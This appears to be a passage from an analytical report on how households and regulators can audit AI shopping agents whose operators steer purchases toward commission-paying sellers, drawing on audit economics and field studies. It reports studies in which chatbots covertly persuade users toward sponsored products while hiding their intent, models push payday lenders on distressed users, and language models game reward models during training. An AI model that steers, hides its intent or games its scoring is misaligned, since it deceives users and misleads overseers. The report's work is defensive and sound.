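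Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two levels of checking to minimise crime. If each increase in checking deters fewer people than the one before, the police should check everyone equally rather than use crackdowns. The household's operator is at the opposite extreme, because checks have no effect on it until they reach the deterrent rate. Many operators with different gains from steering would respond more gradually as a group, so a regulator would have less reason to concentrate its checks.

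When checks are scarce, the household should start with the purchases where each check prevents the largest loss. At the deterrent rates, each check on everyday purchases prevents $60 in overcharges, whatever their price. Each check on flights like the $900 one prevents a loss of $135, because steering a flight costs the household 4.5 times what the operator gains, compared with twice for everyday purchases.

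Crackdowns also depend on people being unable to leave the checked group. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who can choose what to claim, such as applicants for benefits. The auditor announces how likely it is to check each size of claim, and the claimants choose the response that is worst for the auditor from those that are in their own interest. In one example, some people are entitled to a payment of 1 and others to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. Lying gains 1, so everyone claims 2 if the chance of an audit is just below 25 percent, and everyone is honest if it is just above.

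When claims come in more than two sizes, the auditor should not audit the smallest ones, and in the paper's simulations the chance of an audit rises with the size of the claim. If there are too few audits to deter false claims of the largest amount, everyone may claim that amount, and the auditor should use all its audits on those claims. Das and colleagues find that an auditor can do as well with a rule fixed in advance as with one that responds to the claims it receives, provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. The household would therefore gain little from adjusting its checking rates each month based on what the agent has bought.

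An operator can shift some of its steering to purchases that the household is less likely to check. If the household announces that it will check everything above $100, the operator can choose a $95 appliance over a $105 one, but it cannot buy a flight when asked for washing powder. The household should therefore define the groups it announces by what it asked the agent to buy, such as kitchen appliances, and not by anything the agent chooses, such as the price or the seller.

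## What one check can detect and what a run of checks proves

The figure of 20 checks a year is based on the assumption that a check detects half of the steering it covers. How realistic this is depends on what the household does in those 8 minutes.

### Three depths of checking

| Check | Time | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the receipt | 1 minute | A wrong item or quantity, extra fees, a price above the one approved | Nearly all steering |
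| Compare a few offers | 8 minutes | The same product at a lower price, or an obvious cheaper equivalent | Products the household does not think to look for |
| Repeat the search | 15 minutes | Better products that the operator removed from the agent's list | Offers that have expired since the purchase |

A receipt shows what the household bought but not what the agent passed over, so it reveals steering only if it lists a commission. Comparing offers works best for products with a model number, because the household can look up the same item in other shops. It works less well for hotel rooms, since no two are quite alike. Repeating the search can find products that the operator removed, but only if the household uses another source, because the operator's agent may leave them out again.

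Longer checks take more total time to deter steering, so the household does better with 8-minute checks and a full search only when a comparison looks odd.

Even a full search shows only that the agent chose badly, not that the operator arranged it. A pattern across several purchases is stronger evidence. Suppose a fifth of suitable products earn the operator a commission. If the agent's errors were honest, about a fifth of its poor choices should be products that earn one. The chance that at least four out of five poor choices would earn one is less than 1 percent. This test requires knowing which sellers pay commissions, and it can mislead if those sellers tend to be the brands that agents favour anyway. A regulator can get clearer evidence from paired tests of the operator's agent.

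### How much steering people notice unprompted

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American ebook readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, under one of five conditions.

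| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that shows sponsored books first but describes every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tries to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

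Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Compared with that rate, placement alone made little difference. Persuasion had a large effect, which the warning and labels did not significantly reduce.

After participants chose, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants noticed no bias. Only 22.3 percent of those who used the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any, but the books named by those who did were sponsored 80.1 percent of the time.

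A household that sets out to compare prices should detect more steering than these figures suggest, because the participants were asked about bias only after choosing and had been told not to look up the books online. Still, accuracy reached only 35.1 percent among people who had seen a warning and labels, so the household can't assume it would detect 50 percent. If it detected only 9.5 percent of steering, as participants did with the chatbot that hid its intent, it would have to check 53 percent of its purchases to deter the operator.

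A buyer's satisfaction with a purchase doesn't show that the agent chose it honestly. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions.

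The transcripts suggest that a household with a record of the conversation should compare how the agent described the product it recommended with how it described the others. The openly persuasive chatbots rarely invented facts, but they attached caveats to unsponsored books much more often than to sponsored ones, and wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book. Chatbots told to hide their intent still wrote 29 more words.

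The experiment covered one session and one kind of cheap product, and the participants made the final choice themselves. An agent that buys without supervision may leave no conversation to examine.

### Asking for a comparison before the purchase

Some steering can be prevented for less than the cost of a check. In Maier and colleagues' flight experiment, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 percent.

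The second part may have caused most of the reduction, because asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, cut the rate to 2.4 percent. Telling the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut it to 3.7 percent. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser cut it only to 20.1 percent and made no difference to some models.

The household can write the request in a few seconds and reuse it. If an operator would otherwise steer 47 percent of everyday purchases, reducing that to 1 percent would cut the average overcharge from $2.81 to 6 cents a purchase. An 8-minute check costs $3.20 and recovers an average of $3 at most.

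The reduction may be smaller for real purchases, however. Each trial offered only two flights with similar schedules, so choosing the cheapest acceptable one gave the right answer. The cheapest acceptable mattress may be a bad buy, so the household would have to say what quality it wants. The agent also writes the table, so an operator that knew about the request could tell the agent how to present the products, which the experiment did not test.

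Maier and colleagues also did not try the request in their most worrying test, in which a user in financial distress asked for help. The ten open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 95.8 percent of those trials. The researchers doubt that comparison shopping would protect someone in that position.

Asking for a table does not punish an operator that tries to steer purchases, so checks are still needed. The table can make checks easier, though, because it records the options the agent considered and their prices.

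### What 20 checks are likely to catch

Suppose the operator steers one purchase in ten, and a check of a steered purchase has a 50 percent chance of exposing the steering. A randomly chosen check then has a 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, chance of exposing steering and a 95 percent chance of exposing nothing. If the household runs 20 independent checks, the chance that all of them expose nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of catching at least one case is about 64 percent.

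In general, if *s* is the share of purchases that the operator steers and *n* is the number of checks,

chance of at least one exposure = 1 − (1 − *s* × *d*)^*n*

| Share of purchases steered | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 17% |
| 10% | 64% | 30% |
| 25% | 93% | 60% |
| 50% | More than 99% | 85% |

The household is likely to catch an operator that steers heavily but could easily miss one that steers occasionally. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) does the same calculation for audits in which staff at AI companies explain work produced with AI. If 5 percent of audits would find a failure, a company needs 45 audits for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, and 90 audits for a 99 percent chance. Each of the household's checks also has a 5 percent chance of exposing steering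 when the operator steers one purchase in ten, so at 20 checks a year the household would need more than two years to have a 90 percent chance of catching it.

### What a clean record proves

If all 20 checks find nothing, the household can work out how much steering is still consistent with that result. The usual 95 percent limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. With *x* as the chance that one check exposes steering, the limit solves

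(1 − *x*)^20 = 0.05

This gives *x* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9 percent. Since checks expose only half of the steering they examine, the household must divide that figure by 0.5. Twenty clean checks are therefore consistent with a steering rate of up to about 28 percent.

The rule of three approximates the limit on *x* as 3 ÷ *n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *x*, the logarithm of 1 − *x* is about −*x*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. With 20 checks, the rule gives a limit of 15 percent and therefore a steering rate of up to 30 percent, slightly above the exact answer.

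| Clean checks | Highest steering rate at 95% confidence, if *d* is 50% | If *d* is 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 77% |
| 60 | 10% | 27% |
| 120 | 5% | 14% |
| 200 | 3% | 8% |

A sample large enough to deter steering can therefore be far too small to measure it. Twenty checks a year deter the operator because each steered purchase carries a one-in-twenty chance of losing $60, whether or not the household learns anything. Showing that the operator steers less than 5 percent of purchases takes about 120 clean checks, or six years at that pace, and the operator could replace its agent several times in that period. Lijo finds a similar problem with certifying that an AI's work no longer needs checking. In the example with a threshold error rate of 0.85 percent, the worker would need 352 error-free drafts, even if the audits caught every error.

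Households can measure steering much sooner by pooling their results. The group of 1,000 households that shares 200 checks a year could put the upper limit on steering at 3 percent after a year in which the checks find no steering, provided the operator treats all its customers alike.

The limit is not an estimate of how often an operator steers purchases. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits as cautious estimates can backfire when later decisions depend on them. Suppose the household's operator has passed 20 checks and a rival has passed 60, giving limits of 28 and 10 percent. A household that treated these limits as estimates would expect to save more than $200 a year by switching, although neither company has shown any sign of steering.

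Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the results with what is already known. Suppose the household initially thinks that half of all operators never steer and half steer a quarter of purchases. A steering operator would pass 20 checks only 7 percent of the time, so a clean run lowers the probability that the household's operator steers from 50 to about 6 percent. If the household had started at 90 percent, the clean run would lower it only to 38 percent.

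A clean record can also mean that the checks do not work. In an early version of Maier and colleagues' experiment, the AI model that classified the replies used up its output limit before giving an answer, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, although earlier results implied about 65 percent. Planting an overcharge, as in the test of a paid reviewer, would reveal such a fault.

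### What an alarm proves

A check can also indicate steering where there was none. The more expensive product may have been better, perhaps because it had a longer guarantee or arrived sooner, or the price may have fallen since the purchase.

Honest errors also cause false alarms. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested how claims added to product listings affect AI models' recommendations. Popularity claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced the models' accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percent. A purchase swayed by a seller's claim can look just like one the operator steered, even if the operator earns nothing from it.

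Bayes' rule gives the chance that a purchase was steered once a check has raised an alarm. With *a* as the false alarm rate, it is

*s* × *d* ÷ (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *a*)

Suppose the operator steers one purchase in ten, and checks flag 50 percent of steered purchases and 10 percent of honest ones. In 100 checks, 10 steered purchases would produce 5 correct alarms and 90 honest purchases would produce 9 false ones. Only 36 percent of the alarms would be correct.

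| Share of purchases steered | Alarms that are correct, if *a* is 10% | If *a* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 10% | 36% | 74% |
| 25% | 63% | 89% |

The better the checks deter steering, the less an alarm proves. If the operator has stopped steering altogether, every alarm is false.

A second review would make alarms more reliable. If the operator steers one purchase in ten, and an independent reviewer with the same error rates re-examines every alarm, 74 percent of the purchases flagged twice would be steered. But acting only on double alarms would lower the detection rate to 25 percent and the false alarm rate to 1 percent, so the share of purchases that must be checked to deter steering would rise from 12.5 to 21 percent. The two reviewers might also make the same mistake, such as overlooking the longer guarantee.

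Checking with software still requires judgement. Maier and colleagues had three AI models classify the same 1,000 replies from the flight experiment, and the models counted 47, 65 and 71 percent of them as sponsored recommendations.

### How false alarms weaken deterrence

The deterrence condition subtracts the false alarm rate from the detection rate, so cutting false alarms by 5 percentage points strengthens deterrence as much as raising detection by 5 points. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that false alarms weaken deterrence more than missed offences do when people dislike risk, because a person fined wrongly has no proceeds from a theft to offset the fine.

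In the first of two experiments at the University of Milan–Bicocca, 48 students could each take €10 from another participant and faced a €10 fine. When punishment was always accurate, 29.2 percent stole. That rose to 81.3 percent when half of the thieves escaped, and to 86.5 percent when half of the innocent were fined. In a second experiment with 144 students, the gap between the two kinds of error was larger, at 75.0 and 91.7 percent. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the gap to risk aversion, so the gap should matter less for a large operator. The error rates in these experiments were also far higher than the household's, and because the fine only matched the gain, any error made theft pay on average.

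Raising the sanction does not reduce the cost to honest operators. Suppose the operator pays $60 for each alarm and keeps the customer. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, deterrence takes 25 checks a year, and an honest operator pays an average of $150 a year for false alarms. If the sanction were $600, the household would need only two or three checks, but the honest operator would still pay $150 on average. An honest operator might refuse such terms, like the honest borrowers in Duncan and Nolan's model. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2 percent would reduce the average cost to $25.

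### Tolerance bands

Another way to protect honest operators is to ignore alarms until there are more than honest mistakes would produce. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in a simulated marketplace where AI merchants invent product features to win sales. The platform cannot verify the features and sees only complaints, some of which satisfied customers file by mistake. It lowers a merchant's rating only when complaints rise above a tolerance band, set somewhat higher than the expected rate of mistaken complaints. Honest merchants kept 100 percent of their sales with the band and 89 percent without it.

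The band also lets some cheating through. If it allows alarms to exceed the false alarm rate by a margin *m*, an operator can avoid punishment while steering a share of purchases equal to

*m* × *a* ÷ (*d* − *a*)

With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a detection rate of 50 percent and a margin of one half, the household would tolerate alarms on up to 15 percent of checks. The operator could then steer 12.5 percent of purchases, or 25 a year. At a detection rate of 18 percent, it could steer 62.5 percent.

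Exploiting the band takes careful calculation. When Yang and colleagues told language models to stay just inside it, the models invented far too many features and their ratings collapsed. An operator with data on thousands of customers could calculate the limit more accurately.

A single household also makes too few checks to measure its alarm rate well. The table shows the chance that the household would leave the operator within a year, assuming 25 checks and the same error rates.

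| Alarms before the household leaves | Honest operator | Operator that steers a quarter of purchases | Operator that steers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 4 | 24% | 77% | More than 99% |
| 6 | 3% | 38% | More than 99% |

Waiting for six alarms protects an honest operator but gives a dishonest operator more time to profit from steering. An operator that steered every purchase would make 96 purchases on average before the sixth alarm and earn an extra $288, but lose only $60 when the household left. The household would need a sanction about five times as large to deter it.

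The household could instead ignore small price differences. A band of 5 percent would exclude many ordinary differences between shops, but the operator could then overcharge by up to $3 on every $60 purchase, or $600 a year, without risk. With a 2 percent band, it could take at most $240 a year.

Pooling results across households allows a narrower band on the alarm rate. If 1,000 households each made two checks a year, an honest operator with a false alarm rate of 10 percent would have less than a one-in-500 chance of exceeding 12 percent. Setting the band at 12 percent would let the operator steer 5 percent of purchases instead of 12.5 percent.

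## How much audits have deterred human buyers, employees and taxpayers

In most field studies, audits reduced people's misconduct without ending it, even when an audit was certain, and some of the misconduct moved to places where auditors did not look. These effects are more gradual than the deterrence formula assumes, because it treats the operator as a company that steers whenever steering is profitable and stops as soon as it is not.

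### Hospital buyers and village officials

A hospital employee who buys supplies and takes kickbacks from sellers closely resembles an AI agent that steers purchases. Buenos Aires's 33 public city hospitals each buy their own supplies, and in September 1996 the city's health department began to monitor the prices they paid, according to *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina* (Mera, Weinschelbaum and Schargrodsky). *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tracked what the hospitals paid for basic products that hardly vary in quality. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months, then rose as the crackdown lost intensity, but stayed 10 percent below their level before the crackdown.

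Higher pay for the buyers made no difference to prices in the first months, when they could expect close scrutiny. It was associated with lower prices only later, when scrutiny was moderate. This fits the deterrence formula, because a well-paid buyer has more to lose if caught, and the size of that loss matters most when the chance of being caught is neither very high nor very low.

The policy applied to the whole hospital network at once, so the study compares prices before and after, and other changes in those years may explain part of the fall. The monitors could also see what 33 buyers paid for the same product, which a household cannot do unless it pools receipts with others. Publishing prices may not be enough, however. U4's *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption*, which reviews studies of Latin American hospitals, concludes that information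 deters corruption only if buyers also face some chance of detection and punishment.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with government money, usually about $8,900. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers. Government auditors normally visited about 4 percent of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told a random selection of the villages that auditors would certainly inspect their project and read out the findings at a public meeting.

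Olken measured theft without relying on the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with the village's accounts. Some sand always blows off the trucks, so he also built four short test roads to measure how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

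In villages without the announced audit, 27.7 percent of the money for the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages with it, a reduction of about 30 percent. The estimate is imprecise. The reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method and on which works are included, and the smallest estimate is not statistically significant. Theft fell about as much where auditors came only after construction as where they also came during it, so officials were responding to the prospect of an audit and not to the auditors' corrections.

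Olken calculates that the audits were worth their cost. Each audit protected roughly $700, whereas checking one of the household's everyday purchases protects at most $6.

### Why theft survived certain audits

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of these villages, but most of the problems involved paperwork. For example, half had not kept their spending ledger properly, and 38 percent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

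In the household's terms, the checking rate was 100 percent, but the detection rate was low if we count only evidence strong enough to justify punishment. The sanction was often weak too. An earlier version of Olken's paper estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 percent in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report. The experiment did not set election dates, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

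The household could make the auditors' mistake if it checked faithfully but never decided what counts as steering. It should therefore decide beforehand how large a price difference, and for which kinds of product, would make it ask for a refund or leave.

Olken also tested checks by villagers. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which raised attendance by about 40 percent. Missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points overall, a change that was not statistically significant. Missing wages, however, fell by 14 to 22 points, while missing materials hardly changed. Workers had a personal reason to find out whether officials had pocketed their pay, but the whole village shared the loss when gravel went missing. Customers of the same operator have a similar problem, since each can leave the checking to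 the others.

Other villages received anonymous comment forms with the invitations. The forms reduced theft only where schools distributed them. Village officials who handed them out could give them to their own supporters. An operator that chooses which customers receive its satisfaction survey, or which reviews to display, can similarly favor satisfied customers.

### Misconduct that moves

Officials in the Indonesian villages barely exaggerated prices, with or without an announced audit, but they did exaggerate quantities. Anyone can look up the price of a lorry-load of sand, but measuring how much sand is in a road requires digging. Even before the experiment, therefore, theft was concentrated where checks were weakest.

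The announced audits shifted some of the benefit to jobs for relatives of project heads and village officials. The auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These differences are large, since only about 30 percent of all households had such work. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. Olken thinks favouritism is more likely, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but he does not regard the question as settled.

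An operator could respond to price checks in the same way. It could choose a fairly priced washing machine and make its money from the delivery service or a five-year warranty. The household should therefore check everything on the bill and anything it will have to pay for later.

Audits can also change how people buy. In Chile, public bodies can hold an open auction or, with a suitable justification, award a contract directly to a supplier they choose. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audits led these bodies to hold fewer auctions, although the government wanted more and the leaders of its audit office expected audits to encourage them.

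One study used a secret score that helped the audit office decide which public bodies to audit in 2011 and 2012. Bodies just above a cutoff closely resembled those just below it but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit. Those above the cutoff spent a share of their money through auctions that was 7 to 9 points lower, and a share through direct contracts that was 6 to 8 points higher. Buyers justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies. That justification is easy to abuse because a buyer can make almost any purchase urgent by waiting long enough.

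The likely cause was the auditors' checklist. When the audit office recorded its work in more detail for the researchers, its auditors applied about 51 checks to each auction but 19 to each direct contract, and found an average of 4.5 infractions in an auction and 1.8 in a direct contract. Differences in contract size or product type did not explain the gap. An official who used the more transparent procedure was therefore more likely to get into trouble. Few officials expected to lose their jobs over such findings, but in a survey of 213 of them, 73 percent rated the consequences as at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary.

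The shift away from auctions made firms that had not sold to a body before less likely to win its contracts. It also raised prices by 10 to 15 percent for the small group of products that Gerardino and colleagues could compare. That group includes only goods, such as food and fuel, for which buyers had moved away from auctions the most, so the price increase may not apply to other purchases.

A household that reads an agent's comparison table line by line could create the same incentive. A table of ten products gives the household ten chances to find a mistake, while a bare recommendation gives it one. If the household complains about every mistake, the operator will benefit from providing shorter tables. Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors check the same number of steps whichever procedure the buyer used, or focus on whether the buyer had a good reason to avoid an auction. The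 household could similarly check one or two random lines of each table and do a full search when the agent provides no table.

Cheating can also move from one part of a document to another. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied firms in Ecuador after the tax office told them that their reported revenue did not match its own information. The firms then reported more revenue, but for every extra dollar they also reported 96 cents more in costs, which were harder for the tax office to check. An audit of revenue alone would have appeared successful, although the firms paid hardly any more tax.

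### Approval before the purchase

Buyers may also face checks before they pay. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who needed another office to approve their purchases. One group of officers got more freedom to make decisions, another was offered bonuses for good performance, and a third got both.

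Giving officers more freedom but no bonus lowered prices by 9 percent without lowering quality. Prices fell more where the approving office tended to delay purchases until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect except where approvals came promptly, because officers who had to wait for someone else's signature could do little to earn one.

The Punjab result does not contradict the Indonesian one, because the Punjab experiment loosened control before a purchase, while Olken strengthened audits afterwards. VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes that governments should give buyers more freedom and audit them rigorously later. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only greater freedom and bonuses, not stricter audits alongside them.

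The result suggests that a household can lose money by requiring approval before expensive purchases. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the operator has steered the $900 flight. An 8-minute check before payment prevents an average loss of $11.25 and takes $3.20 worth of time. If the fare rises by more than about $8 while the agent waits for the check, the household would have been better off approving the flight immediately. A check after payment avoids the delay and recovers the same amount if the operator pays refunds.

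### Call-centre workers

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) varied how closely workers thought their employer was watching, while the Buenos Aires and Indonesian studies varied how closely the authorities actually watched. The workers telephoned people to ask for charitable donations. They earned more when they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company called back a sample of the supposed donors to check whether they had pledged.

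During the experiment, the company made enough of these calls to measure cheating accurately but varied how many of the false pledges it reported back to employees. Employees who heard about fewer of them had reason to think the company was checking less. The researchers could therefore measure how much people cheated even when the risk of being caught seemed low.

Many employees cheated more when checks seemed rarer, as economists would predict, but many others did not change their behaviour. Those who cheated more tended to think their employer was unfair and did not care about them.

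An operator's managers may vary in the same way, and the household cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. The experiment also supports the earlier point that deterrence depends on how often people believe they will be checked.

### Taxpayers

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports the most informative tax experiment, which used a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. A year later, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

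The audits showed that evasion depended heavily on who reported the income. People failed to report 37 percent of the income that only they could report, but 0.3 percent of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, according to Kleven and colleagues, which implies that people evaded tax on about 2 percent of income overall. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes this low figure more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

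Audits and letters warning of a possible audit both led people to declare more self-reported income. Kleven and colleagues report that the letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit. This is direct evidence that the announced probability matters, but the recipients had no reason to doubt that the tax authority could carry out its threat. A household that sent such a letter to the operator of its AI agent would be less convincing.

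The gap between 37 and 0.3 percent is far larger than any audit effect in these studies. This suggests that users would gain more from independent reports of what operators earn than from a modest increase in checks. If sellers had to tell customers how much commission they paid the operator on each purchase, customers could find suspicious purchases in seconds. The comparison is imperfect because an unreported salary is itself an offence, while a commission only gives the operator a motive to steer purchases.

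### How long the effect lasts

An audit may continue to affect people after it ends, because it changes how likely they think another one is. Brazil's federal government uses a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit, and Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) estimate in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduces later corruption there by 8 percent. They attribute most of this reduction to officials' fear of punishments other than losing an election, such as legal action.

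Evidence on whether audits deter taxpayers is mixed. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2021) used random audits in the United Kingdom and found that people reported more tax for at least five years afterwards. The extra tax over those years was one and a half times what the audits themselves recovered. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) found that American corporations avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit, then became much more careful. They may have avoided more at first because they didn't expect another audit soon.

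| Who faced the checks | First effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital buyers in Buenos Aires | Prices 15 percent lower within nine months | Still 10 percent lower |
| Public bodies in Chile | Fewer auctions in the year of the audit | About half as large in the second year |
| British taxpayers | More tax reported | Still visible after five years, but smaller |
| American corporations | More aggressive tax avoidance | A sharp fall after a few years |

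The Chilean effect was unwanted, but its duration still shows how quickly the memory of an audit can fade. Some of the fading may be only apparent, because the audit office later audited many of the bodies in the comparison group. Staff also changed jobs, and officials in unaudited bodies heard from colleagues elsewhere what auditors looked for.

An operator is more like the American corporations than the British taxpayers, because it can record when customers complain and work out whether one check makes another less likely. The household therefore has another reason to make a new random draw every month.

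### Auditors who depend on the audited

All of this assumes that auditors report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above.

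The researchers changed the system for a random group of factories by assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then repeated some measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

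The experiment introduced these changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. But they would be easy to copy. A consumer organisation could collect a small fee from every household, assign reviewers to purchases by lottery and have a second reviewer repeat a sample of the checks. Operators should have no say in who reviews them, because a certificate from a reviewer the operator hired is roughly equivalent to the audits in Gujarat before the reform, when factories hired their own auditors.

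Honest inspectors are not enough to ensure compliance either. Duflo and colleagues' *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a later experiment in Gujarat, in which the state's own inspectors visited a random group of factories twice as often, with the extra visits required to be random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of these than the visits inspectors chose themselves. Most factories could therefore receive more visits without a much greater risk of punishment.

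This is the clearest field evidence against relying on random checks alone. Random checks deter only conduct that someone is willing to punish, and when only the worst offenders face a penalty, an inspector's local knowledge can help a great deal in finding them. A household that would leave its operator only over a large overcharge is in much the same position as the regulator, because it too would punish only the worst conduct.

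### Whether checks cause resentment

Checks could also make behaviour worse. Some people do a job well because they like it or feel trusted, and they may make less effort if someone starts to control them.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) showed in *The Hidden Costs of Control* that people can give less when a minimum is required of them. In their laboratory game, one player, the agent, received 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received two points for each point given. The principal could either require a small minimum or leave the choice entirely to the agent. Agents gave an average of 17.5 points when the principal required at least 10, and 23 when the principal left them free. Most principals imposed no minimum, which suggests they expected this.

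Later work has also found that control can make agents do less, but the effect looks smaller. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the game four times with 476 participants. Many agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but this loss was usually too small to outweigh what the principal gained by imposing a minimum on agents who would otherwise have given almost nothing. Dickinson and Villeval (2008), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, used a real task and checks on performance. Most people worked harder when their principal monitored them more. They also found some evidence that very close monitoring reduced effort, mainly when the principal and agent knew each other and the agent's work affected the principal's income.

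The original game is also a poor model of a spot check. Its principals set limits in advance on what agents could do, as a spending cap does, and every agent knew that a particular person had decided to distrust them. The household checks purchases after they are made and chooses them at random, so being checked is not an accusation.

An operator is a company, so a customer's distrust is unlikely to affect whether it accepts commissions. Inspections could, however, affect its employees. If the engineers who rank products are proud of treating users fairly, intrusive inspections could persuade them that only the inspected results count. A regulator that sends inspectors into the operator's offices should take this risk seriously. A household that compares prices at home need not, because the engineers will never know about it.

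A review after the purchase could cause resentment in the agent itself, or affect its choice, only if the operator or the household had told it to expect one. Language models learn from human writing, including complaints about distrustful bosses, so an agent might respond to such a warning in unexpected ways. Only experiments on the models can show whether it does.

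## Whether the prospect of checks changes what AI models do

Checks could influence a purchase by deterring the operator from steering it, by affecting how the operator trains its model, or by changing how the model behaves during a single task.

### The operator, training and a single task

Deterrence theory applies directly to the operator, which earns the commission and could lose the customer, but the model has no money at stake. In Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, models adjusted less to the size of the commission than to how wealthy the user was. If the operator's gains have little effect on models, its potential losses may have just as little.

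Training with checks can change a model's behavior even if the model does not expect to be checked. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If checks lower the scores of steered purchases, the model will steer less after training. A low score has the same effect whether or not anyone profited from the purchase, so training can also reduce honest errors, which the prospect of a check cannot prevent.

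The household's own checks affect training only if the operator uses the results. An operator could score each purchase by its profit after refunds and the cost of lost customers. Checks would then lower the average score for steering, but they would make no difference if the operator counted only commissions.

During a single task, a model can respond to the prospect of a check only if it reads a mention of one or has learned in training to expect one.

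### Audits during training

The most direct evidence on training comes from text rather than shopping. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, instead of people to score a language model's answers. The language model then learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, call the undeserved part of the score "rent", by analogy with a firm that profits from its regulator's mistakes. Treating the average score from two larger reward models as the true quality, they found that rent made up 41 to 66 percent of the improvement in scores during training.

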